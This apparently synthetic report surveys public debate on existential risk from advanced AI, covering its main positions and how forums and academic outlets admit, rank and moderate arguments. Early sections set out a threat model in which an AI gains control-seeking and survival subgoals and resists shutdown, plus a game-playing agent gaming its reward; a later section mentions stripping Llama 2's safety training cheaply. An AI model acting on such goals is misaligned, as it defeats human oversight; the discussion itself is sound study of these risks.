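# Public discussion of existential risk from advanced AI: its venues and norms

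## What is being debated, where, and how the quality of debate can be judged

The public discussion of existential risk from advanced AI is about whether future AI systems, far more capable than today's, could kill everyone or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. People have debated this on mailing lists and specialist forums, in books and journals, on social media, in the press and before governments. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent and said in the same message that current models do not pose an extinction threat, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

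An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that builds the most capable general AI models.

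Participants also exchange figures for "p(doom)", a person's stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe, often extinction. Definitions and time frames vary, so the figures seldom measure the same thing. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, quote a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent. The survey question assumed that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people, and it asked about the long run. Hubinger's figure is unconditional and covers ten years.

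### The main positions

The case that extinction is a serious risk starts from an ordinary fault in AI training. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary that itself gives the risk low priority, describes an agent that developers trained to collect points in a computer race. The agent learned to circle the course collecting points and never finished. This mistake is harmless in a game, but the argument is that a generally intelligent system with an equally careless goal would develop subgoals, such as controlling its surroundings and surviving, because being shut down would prevent it from achieving almost any goal. People would try to stop it, and if it were much more capable than they are, they would probably lose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard illustration is a superintelligent system with the goal of making paper clips, which takes resources from everything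 else and then treats the people who object as an obstacle.

Other participants reply that nobody has shown enough of this to base policy on it. At a panel convened by the magazine WIRED in 2026, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, formerly a safety specialist at OpenAI, argued that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers call for rigorous evaluation, as Mediafax reports in *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*. Her example of such a danger is the use of AI models in running nuclear systems. The fullest statement of a sceptical view is "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. As Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, they see AI as a technology of great importance but of a known kind, like electricity,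 the car and the internet.

A person can also grant that the danger is real and still hold that present harms matter more. A Brookings commentary of July 2025 accepts that alignment is an unsolved problem and that protective measures will become necessary, but urges policymakers and researchers to spend most of their limited time on nearer risks. (The commentary discloses that Meta, which develops AI models, is a donor to Brookings.) Part of the reasoning was that the danger was far off, since the AI agents of the time were nowhere near doing AI research even at a technician's level. That premise now looks much weaker. In November 2026 the research firm METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping to improve them, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic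 shares* (2026). The rest of the argument, that attention is scarce and that people are suffering harm now, does not depend on how far off superintelligence is. It does assume that concern about extinction draws attention away from other AI harms rather than from matters unrelated to AI, which could be checked.

Some critics challenge the source of the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry itself has imposed this idea on the public. That is hard to accept literally, because the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and enthusiasts were arguing about the dangers of superintelligence by email in 2000, fifteen years before OpenAI was founded. The dates are consistent with a weaker claim, that company warnings have made an old idea as prominent as it is now.

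Much of the disagreement between believers and sceptics is about self-improvement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario "AI 2027" also appeared in April 2025, expects a loop to begin within two to ten years, with AI systems building better AI systems. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls this its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, and argues that their estimates of what AI cannot do will cease to matter if the loop happens. Each side's policy advice follows from its forecast. As their critic oliviahelens summarises them in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning a society better able to absorb many kinds of shock, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. For anyone who expects the loop, the serious mistake is to wait for the kind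 of evidence Khlaaf asks for, because it might arrive only with the system itself.

### The venues, from mailing lists to mass attention

The earliest regular discussion took place on mailing lists for enthusiasts of future technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the best-known people warning about AI, complained that members of one of these, the Extropians list, talked too little about what to do now (Yudkowsky 1999, *LIST*). He then created SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), a list whose subjects included superintelligent AI and existential risk. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. On SL4, critics could check an argument before its author published it. In June 2006, for instance, Yudkowsky was circulating a draft paper on AI and existential risk that cited a problem he believed was general to certain machine learning methods.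 Hibbard objected, in an email to the whole list, that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated any general problem (Hibbard 2006, *Two draft papers*).

Blogs allowed longer arguments. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human rationality that started in November 2006. Their exchange of posts there on how suddenly AI might surpass people was later collected in a book.

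LessWrong followed in February 2009, seeded with Yudkowsky's posts. It added a community, with Reddit-style software that let readers write as well as read, and at its height it drew more than 15,000 page views a day. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky had grown frustrated with the reasoning on SL4 and decided to teach the skills he thought AI safety research required, while also looking for new researchers. This origin matters for judging the site, because a forum that has carried much of this debate began partly as a training ground for one side of it. Activity sank in 2015 and 2016, and a new team revived the site from 2017 (Bloom, 2019, *A brief history of LessWrong*).

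The Effective Altruism Forum opened on 10 September 2014 for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. It ran on LessWrong's code and kept its karma system, in which users gain or lose points when others vote on their posts and comments. It added comparisons between AI risk and other causes, which now competed for the same donors and careers. Nobody planned it as a venue for AI. *Announcing The Effective Altruism Forum* predicted that few users would want to discuss the technical side of AI there, and one commenter hoped the forum would not end up with 10% of its conversations about AI risk and only 1% about policy.

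Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also published in 2014, put the argument into a form that people outside the forums could read, cite and review. That year the physicist Stephen Hawking joined the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell in a public warning. The next year brought an open letter on AI, a conference in Puerto Rico and the founding of OpenAI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists all three as signs that the subject was entering the mainstream, but the sequence of dates does not show how much of this the book caused.

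The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum on 29 October 2018 as a dedicated hub for technical researchers. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) lists making it easier for newcomers to get into the research as one of the forum's core goals.

Two open letters brought the claim to the general public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI labs to pause "giant AI experiments" and raised the prospect of nonhuman minds that might replace people. In May hundreds of prominent people, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The letters made the claim more respectable, and after May 2023 nobody could say that only hobbyists believed it. But the letters offered little argument, and the May statement attracted so many signatures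 partly because it gave no probability, date or mechanism that the signatories might have disagreed about.

Mass attention came in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning on the social network X that drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother who came across such warnings from AI insiders on her phone as she walked home from her children's school. This was a new audience of people who had never sought out the subject. Many of them may already have half-believed that AI would destroy humanity. In a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, 53 per cent thought this somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

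The Business Times column gives three possible explanations for warnings from people who know the technology at first hand. These insiders may be badly wrong, they may be exaggerating for relevance or funding, or they may be right. No single post can settle which explanation is correct. That can be settled, if at all, only through a debate good enough for others to test the insiders' claims.

### Discourse impairment

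Critch and Krueger call it "discourse impairment" when people and institutions fail to assess and address existential risks from AI together because communicating about the subject is too difficult. ARCHES, their long study of how technical AI research could reduce the risk of extinction, lists this as one of four hazardous social conditions that make a catastrophic AI system more likely. The others are unsafe races between developers, the economic displacement of humans, and a decline in human abilities through reliance on machines.

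They describe four ways this could happen. One is alarmism, in which people stop listening to any warnings after enough of them prove unreasonable. Another is politicization, in which a factual question becomes a mark of party or group loyalty, as happened with climate change. Researchers might also come to see their own exchanges as information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm, and so stop working together on safety. Finally, if the subject reminds people of films, they may take it less seriously than it deserves.

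Alarmism can do harm both by raising false alarms and by leading careful people to hold back for fear of seeming alarmist. Critch and Krueger cite 2013 research arguing that climate scientists may understate their risk estimates for this reason. A listener then cannot tell whether a low estimate is sincere or has been reduced from a higher one. People who cannot discuss a view freely also lose the chance to find out what is wrong with it.

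As a preventive measure, Critch and Krueger propose monitoring whether AI researchers feel comfortable stating their honest views to each other and to the public, and whether public and expert opinion agree. They have no technical remedy and look to social science for help.

The account lists plausible dangers, most of them inferred from climate change or general experience, and includes no measurements of the AI debate. It is also one-sided. It includes alarmism only because false warnings discredit later ones, but a debate fails equally if it leads a society to spend heavily against a danger that never existed. Agreement between the public and the experts is also a doubtful sign of a healthy debate when the experts disagree as widely as Hubinger and Khlaaf do.

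### Four criteria

The later sections apply criteria developed for this report. They are meant to be usable by people who think the risk is negligible and by people who think it is grave, so none of them depends on whether a debate raises or lowers concern.

The first test is whether participants find errors and correct them. Hibbard's objection on SL4 is an example of finding an error. Correcting errors means changing what one says when evidence comes in, as the AI Futures Project did in November 2026 when it moved its forecast five months earlier and gave METR's results as the main new reason. A forecaster who only ever moved their forecast in one direction, whatever the results, would fail this test.

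The second is that people answer their opponents' strongest arguments. Remarks about an opponent's motives do not count, even if they are accurate. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) is a better example, because in it the two camps wrote jointly about where they agree.

The third is that outsiders have enough information to take part, which requires more than access to the debate. Anyone could read the warnings of September 2026, but outsiders had no way to examine what the insiders had seen inside their companies.

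The fourth is that the debate informs decisions, though governments need not do what people worried about existential risk ask. Brookings notes that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris AI summit, after two years of international conferences focused on safety. The debate informed that shift if policymakers had weighed the arguments and found them weak, but not if they had simply tired of the subject.

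These criteria can conflict, as they did on the Alignment Forum. At its launch it had between 50 and 100 members, mostly researchers from a handful of institutions, and only they could post there directly. In so small a group, someone who can spot the error in a faulty proof soon reads it, and nobody has to explain the basics first. The same rule excluded everyone else whom the research might affect. Outsiders could read the posts and comment on copies at LessWrong, but their comments appeared on the Alignment Forum only if someone with the power to promote them did so. Opening the forum to everyone would have removed that barrier, but it would probably have made the discussion somewhat less accurate, because members would have spent more of their time on objections they had already dealt with.

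## How LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum admit, rank and moderate posts

The Alignment Forum protects the quality of its discussion by choosing who may post. LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) let anyone submit something, so moderators and then voters sort the contributions afterward. Many people who research AI risk or advise on policy read these two sites, so the sorting affects which arguments they encounter.

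### From submission to the front page

LessWrong's moderators read every new user's first post or comment before it goes live. The site's guide for newcomers lists what they look for, including a clear introduction, some grasp of the site's ideas about reasoning, and a sign that the writer knows what others have already argued there. Newcomers may dispute a view that most regular users hold, but the moderators may reject a post that doesn't respond to the existing arguments for that view. They set a higher standard for AI than for other subjects because AI brings so many new people to the site. They give feedback to writers whose first submission they reject, and publish the rejected text, without the username, on a page where anyone can check the decision.

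That page is a useful safeguard because a suspicious reader could use it to count how often the moderators rejected competent posts that disagreed with them. Requiring familiarity with earlier discussion has a less certain effect. It spares regular readers from seeing the same beginner's objection every week, but LessWrong's arguments about AI fill hundreds of posts, some more than 20 pages long. An economist with a good objection would have to read many of these to find out whether anyone had already answered it.

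The EA Forum's moderators also check first contributions, but for the narrower purpose of stopping spam, according to the forum's instructions. Users who pass the check can post without review.

The Alignment Forum is much harder to join. Applicants must first gain "significant trust" from existing members, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. The forum's moderators say that one way to do this is to post a lot of very good alignment work to LessWrong, and that working on alignment professionally is not enough. A university researcher who has published only in journals may therefore have to build a reputation on LessWrong before joining.

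After a post is published, moderators decide whether it belongs on the front page or only on the author's personal blog, where few people will see it. The EA Forum and LessWrong's list of latest posts both place posts higher the newer they are and the more karma they have, whereas the engagement ranking used by social media companies orders a feed by how each user is likely to react. A post that gains no new votes sinks as it ages, which keeps the page fresh but makes early votes especially important. This probably disadvantages long technical posts, since the readers best able to judge them need the most time before they vote.

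### How votes add up

Readers vote a post or comment up if they want to see more of its kind and down if they want to see less. One click casts an ordinary vote, and holding the button down casts a strong one. Votes from users with more karma count for more. An ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 points once the voter has 1,000 karma. The table shows the value of a strong vote as of April 2025, according to the site's voting page, written by jimrandomh and others.

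| Voter's karma | Strong vote | Voter's karma | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 25,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 50,000 | 11 |
| 250 | 4 | 75,000 | 12 |
| 500 | 5 | 100,000 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 175,000 | 14 |
| 2,500 | 7 | 250,000 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 500,000 | 16 |

Most of an experienced user's extra influence comes from strong votes. Suppose nine new users each give a post an ordinary downvote, taking away 9 points in total. If a user with 25,000 karma then gives it a strong upvote, which adds 10 points, the post ends up 1 point above where it started. An ordinary upvote from the same user would add only 2 points, leaving the post 7 points below where it started. One user complained that holding a button a little longer should not make an opinion count six times as much.

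Voting power rises slowly with karma. From 100 karma upwards, a tenfold increase adds only three to five points to a strong vote, and no vote counts for more than 16. This prevents any one person from controlling what others see, but a small group can still have a large effect. For example, strong votes from ten users with 25,000 karma each can cancel out the ordinary votes of a hundred newcomers.

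LessWrong has a separate agreement vote on comments, so a reader can upvote a comment as worth reading and also mark it as wrong. The agreement vote changes neither the author's karma nor the comment's position on the page, so a good objection can stay prominent even when the votes show that most readers disagree with it. As of March 2025, the site offered this vote only on comments, although its guide asks people to judge posts in the same spirit. This is a significant gap because most new arguments start in posts, and readers who think a post is well argued but mistaken have to explain this in a comment or let their disagreement affect the post's karma.

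### Limits on users with low karma

Low karma also limits how often a person can write. The LessWrong team considered such limits in 2023, when a magazine article by Yudkowsky and other news about AI brought a rush of new users. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, a moderator suggested a default of one comment a day and one post a week, which users could escape by gaining upvotes. The team adopted a looser version. As of January 2025, users with less than 5 karma could write three comments a day and two posts a week. Users with negative karma could write one comment a day and one post every two weeks.

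The moderators also tried stricter limits based on a user's last 20 posts and comments. If these had a combined score of −5 or lower, with downvotes from at least four people, the software limited the user to one comment a day. The four-person minimum was there so that one angry person could not trigger the limit alone.

Users soon found faults in this rule. One pointed out that his last 20 comments went back months, so a rule meant to cool heated exchanges was slowing down someone who rarely commented. Another complained that a single strong downvote from the person he was arguing with could be enough to trigger it. A moderator looked into this and agreed that the safeguard was weak, because people who write a lot collect a few downvoters even when most readers like their work, so one more strong downvote can trigger the limit. The team later restricted the escalating limits to users whose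 total karma was negative. The forum did well here on the first of the four criteria, since users found an error in public and the people responsible corrected it.

The correction did not help newcomers, who have no accumulated karma to protect them. In *An Anecdote*, a new user of the EA Forum describes waiting at least five days to post because of negative karma, most of it from one comment. The comment called it ironic to debate rights for AI while people still contest basic human rights. Nobody explained the downvotes, and the user concluded that the forum does not welcome dissent. That may be right, but voters may also have thought that the remark avoided the question under discussion, and an outsider cannot tell which explanation is correct.

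### Text written by AI

LessWrong's first rule on AI-assisted writing required authors to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, include nothing they had not verified, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted that the style condition had amounted to a ban, and that they had enforced it mostly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones.

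Since March 2026, LessWrong has required authors to put text that a model wrote or substantially revised into a labelled block that names the model. They may use AI for research or light editing without a label if the words remain their own. Software scans the rest of each post and rejects the post if that text looks too much like a model's. This check now applies to established users as well.

The moderators' main reason is that a post is a kind of testimony. When someone writes that a result surprised them, readers learn what that person expected and can ask why. If a model wrote the sentence, the author may find when questioned that they do not hold the view at all. This reason is strong in a debate about existential risk because much of the evidence is people's judgements about events that have never happened, and readers need to know whose judgements they are weighing.

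Neel Nanda, who writes on LessWrong about the inner workings of AI models, objected that several of his widely read posts would need the label. He dictates a draft, has a model tidy it, then edits the result. The moderators answered that the detector had scored those posts zero and that his method was acceptable. However, they would not let authors decide for themselves whether they stood behind every sentence, because even experienced users had often judged this badly. One moderator wanted to go further and make the blocks look like quotations, so that readers skimming a post would not mistake them for the author's own text.

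The EA Forum leaves more of the judgement to its readers. Its moderators first asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some people disclosed when they didn't need to, and others posted low-effort generated text and claimed to have edited it thoroughly. Under its July 2026 policy, the EA Forum (2026) runs a detector called Pangram on every post and, depending on the result, labels the post as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or leaves it unlabelled. It does not label comments. Moderators also move low-quality writing off the front page, and they expect this to include almost all fully generated posts.

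One commenter argued that such labels use the wrong criterion. Someone who accepts a model's faulty research and puts it into their own words receives no label, while someone who checks every step but lets the model draft the text does. This is a fair objection if the purpose is accuracy, because the labels show only who chose the words.

### Experienced judgement or groupthink

Supporters of weighted votes worry that if every vote counted equally, a crowd drawn by one news story could determine what regular readers see, and might leave the next week. Weighting also makes it less worthwhile to create sockpuppets, which are extra accounts that one person uses to vote for their own posts, because it takes ten new accounts to match one strong vote from a user with 25,000 karma. (LessWrong forbids sockpuppets, and also forbids asking other people for upvotes.) Karma is also some evidence of good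 judgement, since people usually earn it by writing many things that others found useful.

But karma measures the approval of earlier voters, whose own influence depended on the approval of voters before them. If the first users shared a mistaken belief, the system would give extra weight to later users who shared it. Yudkowsky started LessWrong partly to teach people how to think about AI, so its early users were not a random sample of opinion on the subject. Weighted voting could have preserved their views even if everyone voted in good faith.

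*Against EA community received wisdom*, an EA Forum post, questions the reliance on comments and upvotes. It points out that decision-makers have neither the time nor the expertise to check technical work, so they need an institution to do it for them. Nearly every academic discipline has settled on peer review, in which specialists assess a paper before publication. This is a good argument for outside review of technical results, but it is weaker for the question of whether AI could cause human extinction, because there is no settled discipline to draw reviewers from.

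According to one of LessWrong's moderators, users usually upvote good posts that support the common view and give even more upvotes to good posts that attack it. For a long time the site's most upvoted post was a critique of the institute Yudkowsky had founded to work on AI, written by Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell. The moderator thinks people who complain that they lost karma for dissenting have usually argued badly or repeated an old point without addressing the standard replies.

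The same moderator also says that weak posts tend to gain a few points if they support the common view and lose a few if they oppose it. This is milder than suppression, but it matters because of the rate limits. If two newcomers of equal, modest ability joined on the same day, and only one agreed with most users about AI, within a week only that one might be free to comment as often as they liked. The other would have fewer chances to improve. Over several years, this could leave the forum with a few highly regarded critics and not many ordinary ones.

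All of this rests on one moderator's impressions and a few famous examples. Karnofsky was already well known, so his success is weak evidence of how voters treat a stranger. Researchers could test this better by asking readers from outside the community to rate the quality of a sample of posts without seeing their scores, then comparing the karma of agreeing and dissenting posts with the same rating. The data are easy to obtain, since LessWrong's software lets researchers download posts with their votes and authors' karma.

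### Written and unwritten norms

LessWrong's guide describes a culture in which people try to find out what is true rather than win arguments. They say what would change their minds and admit when somebody has convinced them. They are also expected to answer the most reasonable version of an opponent's argument. The guide presents much of this as culture rather than official rules, but moderators and voters reward people who follow it. LessWrong advises newcomers who comment to state their reasoning, make concrete predictions and argue about ideas, not people.

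Users also state probabilities, and are encouraged to write that an event has a 1 per cent chance or less where most people would call it extremely unlikely. This makes disagreements easier to see, since two people who both call extinction "a real possibility" may find that one means 2 per cent and the other 60. It also lets others check a forecaster's record once the outcomes of enough predictions are known. Nobody can check a single forecast of extinction this way, and a precise figure can make a guess seem more reliable than it is.

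Some norms are harder for a newcomer to see. *The Seeker's Game*, a set of vignettes posted on the EA Forum, describes a writer called Adrian who develops his ideas through parables and free association. Before posting on LessWrong, he restructures the text and adds citations and explicit arguments because he expects readers to dismiss it otherwise. These changes may well improve his posts, since explicit arguments are easier to criticise. But they also hide how he reached his conclusions, even though the community greatly values showing one's real reasons.

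The norm against spreading information hazards goes further, because people who follow it keep some true or possibly true ideas to themselves. The best-known case is Roko's basilisk. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it. If so, people would become targets by learning of the idea. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years. He later said that he had not thought the argument was correct, but had been shocked that someone who believed in such a danger would publish it.

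The ban on discussing the basilisk made the idea famous. Moderators could not remove copies from other sites, and the secrecy suggested to outsiders that the community took the threat seriously. Few philosophers or AI researchers find the argument persuasive, and an open discussion would probably have exposed its weaknesses quickly. Instead, outsiders came to associate LessWrong with it. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), for example, introduces the site through earlier research on the "eschatological and implicitly religious" thought experiments that emerged there, and uses the basilisk to illustrate them.

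A working method for making a pathogen more dangerous would harm people whether or not anyone debated it, so the basilisk case does not show that people should publish everything. The basilisk could do harm only if the argument was sound, and banning discussion removed the most reliable way to check. A moderator who suspects that an argument would be harmful if sound could ask a few critics to examine it privately before deciding, although some of them would need to be people who do not share the moderator's assumptions.

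Users disagree more often about harshness. Some moderators worry that confused or hostile commenters drive away people doing serious work. They advise against comments that seem meant to make someone look stupid, and they sometimes limit how often a person may comment instead of banning them, partly to keep quarrels from escalating. Defenders of blunt criticism reply that it is worse for a critic to stop exposing bad arguments than for an author to leave after having one exposed. Downvotes can also discourage people. One LessWrong user said he put less effort into posts because anyone could downvote them heavily without giving a reason.

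Both sides describe something real, but they rely mostly on testimony, and the people who left are the least likely to give it. It would help to know whether authors post less after a harsh comment than after a polite one that makes the same criticism. If they do, the forum would lose little through civility and would keep more people in the discussion. If authors leave just as often after polite criticism, the moderators would have less reason to restrict blunt critics.

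### What users wrote about before and after ChatGPT

A team of researchers measured how LessWrong's discussion of AI risk changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and published the results on the site. The team collected posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" from the year before the release and the year after it. It found 901 posts by 454 authors and kept 884 of the posts after cleaning the data.

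The researchers first read a few posts closely and found two ways of writing about risk. "Abstract" posts reasoned about future systems, such as a superintelligence whose goals lead it to kill everyone. "Tangible" posts dealt with what people could do with existing models. In one of these, the authors showed they could remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model for less than $200.

To classify all 884 posts, the researchers wrote 32 example sentences for each category. They used a language model to convert the examples and posts into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers, and measured how close each post was to each example. A post's score for a category was 70 per cent its similarity to the closest example and 30 per cent its average similarity to all 32. Each post went into the category with the higher score.

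Three members of the team also classified 40 of the posts by hand and then agreed on the right answer for each. The software matched these answers 85 per cent of the time. This is respectable, given that any two of the coders agreed only about 80 per cent of the time before they discussed the posts. But 40 is a small sample, and the result is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 71 to 93 per cent.

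The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5 per cent in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5 per cent in the year after. The researchers thought this probably exaggerated the change, because many posts mixed both kinds of risk and the method forced each post into one category. So they repeated the analysis with a continuous score, using only the 55 per cent of posts that the software had classified most confidently. The shift remained, at 0.41 standard deviations, which is conventionally between small and medium. A smaller shift followed the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, but it disappeared under the strictest confidence thresholds.

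This is reasonable evidence that LessWrong's users respond to events, but not that they became less worried about superintelligence. The share of abstract posts can fall while their number grows. If the total had risen from 280 posts to 600, for instance, abstract posts would have increased from about 200 to about 363. The study also had no comparison group. Almost everyone who wrote about AI paid more attention to chatbots in 2023, so the forum may have changed no more than newspapers did.

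The researchers also asked whether the two kinds of post came from separate camps. They reported that 94 per cent of authors had written both kinds when they counted nearly all posts, but only 2.3 per cent when they counted just the clearest examples, and concluded that most users take part in one shared discussion. The 94 per cent figure cannot apply to all 454 authors. At most 349 of the 884 posts (39.5 per cent) were tangible, so if each post had one author, no more than 77 per cent of authors could have written one. The figure may cover only people who posted several times, but even among them, someone whose posts are all ambiguous could land in both categories by chance. The 2.3 per cent figure is also hard to interpret, because a strict threshold leaves few posts per author, and someone with one remaining post cannot appear in both groups. The study therefore does not show whether the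 same people changed their subject or new people arrived with a different one.

### The charge of insularity

The framing study treats LessWrong as a discussion that adjusts to events, while other researchers see the forums as part of a system that reproduces its own beliefs. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They examine this in web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

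These activities reinforce one another. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. The student takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evening. Such people carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. Large donations in 2022 from a fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX helped the community expand, and the community remained strong after FTX went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot properly evaluate the community's claims without understanding how its members combine moral conviction with claims to knowledge.

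The study's account of how people enter the field is convincing and fits LessWrong's origins. It is less useful for judging whether the field's claims are true. Physicists also learn from other physicists, read the same books and hire each other's students. A closed community becomes a problem when nobody outside it tests its members' claims. The study deliberately focuses on AI safety and does not examine other communities in depth, so it cannot show that this one is more closed than most.

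Some evidence suggests that outside testing is rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations seriously. The study was a pilot with a single coder, and with so few papers, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie did not code a matching set of ordinary AI papers, which might have done no better.

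Transformer also makes this charge, and it has closer ties to the community because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work. It describes a small field whose members often live, work and socialise together in a few places, and warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. It also reports that researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle language, complain that newcomers from AI safety rediscover existing methods because they do not engage with mainstream academic venues. David Krueger, the co-author of ARCHES, asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in those venues. The usual reasons were that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

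People in the field defend these habits mainly for their speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. According to the article, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum also provide quick, detailed and good-faith discussion that traditional venues seldom offer, and anyone can read it for free. These advantages do not answer the complaint about rediscovered methods, because a fast reply from someone who has read the same things as the author will often miss what a slower reviewer from another field would notice.

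The separation also has causes on the other side. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) observes that people who study AI ethics and people who work on alignment come from different disciplines and have often had no substantive contact, so each group can misread the other. Mainstream computer science may not be neutral either. Ahmed and colleagues' study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. According to Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), its editors argued that the power and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what people can say in computer science publications. If they are right, alignment researchers who moved their work to those publications would gain new critics but also face new pressures.

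When a user shared Ahmed and colleagues' study on LessWrong, the short exchange below it was about the writing. One reader found the introduction hard to read and could not identify its main point. The user who had shared the study replied that they had not written it and had only thought it might interest people there. Neither discussed whether the community was insular. One quiet thread is weak evidence about a site with thousands of readers, and the complaint may have been fair, but the exchange did not meet the forum's own standard of answering a critic's strongest argument.

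## What academic outlets accept and check

Someone who has argued on a forum that AI threatens humanity can also take the argument to an academic outlet, where people outside the forum decide whether to publish it. Alex Flint's 2021 essay "AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists" makes a simple argument of this kind that does not depend on an experiment. Navaie summarises it in four steps: highly capable AI is likely this century; rapid shifts in power have historically brought existential danger; companies that deploy AI for profit and without coordination increase the risk; and prudence therefore demands precaution. Someone with such an argument could post it as a preprint, submit it to a machine-learning conference or send it to a philosophy journal.

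### From forum post to preprint

A preprint is a paper that its author makes public before or without peer review. Computer scientists post most of theirs on arXiv, an online archive. New authors need an endorsement before they can post. According to its *latest news* page, arXiv stopped accepting an institutional email address as an endorsement on 21 January 2026, so even university researchers may find it harder to post their first paper.

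Volunteer moderators with the highest degree in their field then check that the paper is original, interesting to researchers, neutral in tone and laid out like a scholarly article. This is not peer review, and the moderators, unlike LessWrong's, do not tell authors what is wrong with a paper they decline. A paper that passes usually appears within days, and anyone can read it for free.

Flint's argument would have trouble getting onto arXiv. According to its *Policies for specific content types*, arXiv typically does not accept opinion pieces, proposals for future research or information about political causes, and adding a demand to pause AI development would bring the argument close to the last of these. The preference for results dates back to at least 2022, when *moderating principles*, a blog post on screening arXiv's computer science papers, ruled out short papers that sketch an idea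 without substantive results, even if the idea is novel and a workshop has already published it.

On 31 October 2025 arXiv tightened its practice for two kinds of computer science paper: review articles, which survey existing work, and position papers, which argue for a view and need not report new results. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that these papers must now pass peer review and be accepted by a journal or conference before they are submitted to arXiv. 404 Media, which linked the change to a flood of AI-generated papers, at first implied that arXiv had stopped taking any computer science paper still under review. It then corrected the story, because the restriction covers only those two kinds.

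The rule is a reasonable defence for volunteers, since a language model can produce a passable survey or opinion piece in minutes. But arguments about existential risk are usually papers of this kind, and the rule removes the main benefit of posting them as preprints, which is speed. Authors can still post elsewhere, though they lose arXiv's readership. The Stanford Digital Repository offered Stanford's researchers immediate posting and a permanent identifier, and *moderating principles* had already recommended Zenodo, which is open to every field. Some authors may attach a small experiment to what is really an argument, hoping that the moderators will class it as research.

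arXiv does host disagreement, in a slow form. A critic may post one comment on a given paper, and the paper's authors may post a reply. Anything further has to go into new versions of those two documents. This suits a carefully prepared objection better than it suits the quick questions by which people on a forum often discover that they have misunderstood each other.

### Position papers at ICML and NeurIPS

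In computer science, a paper at a major conference counts much as a journal article does in other fields. For a long time, these conferences had little room for papers that only argued a position. *Computer Science Venues Should Publish Position Papers* (2023) argued that much of the community missed discussions about the direction of the field because they took place on social media, over dinner and at invitation-only workshops. It proposed peer-reviewed tracks for position papers. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran one in 2024, and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) followed in 2025. *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Rudin, 2025) presented the track as a way for researchers to discuss how their methods affect the world.

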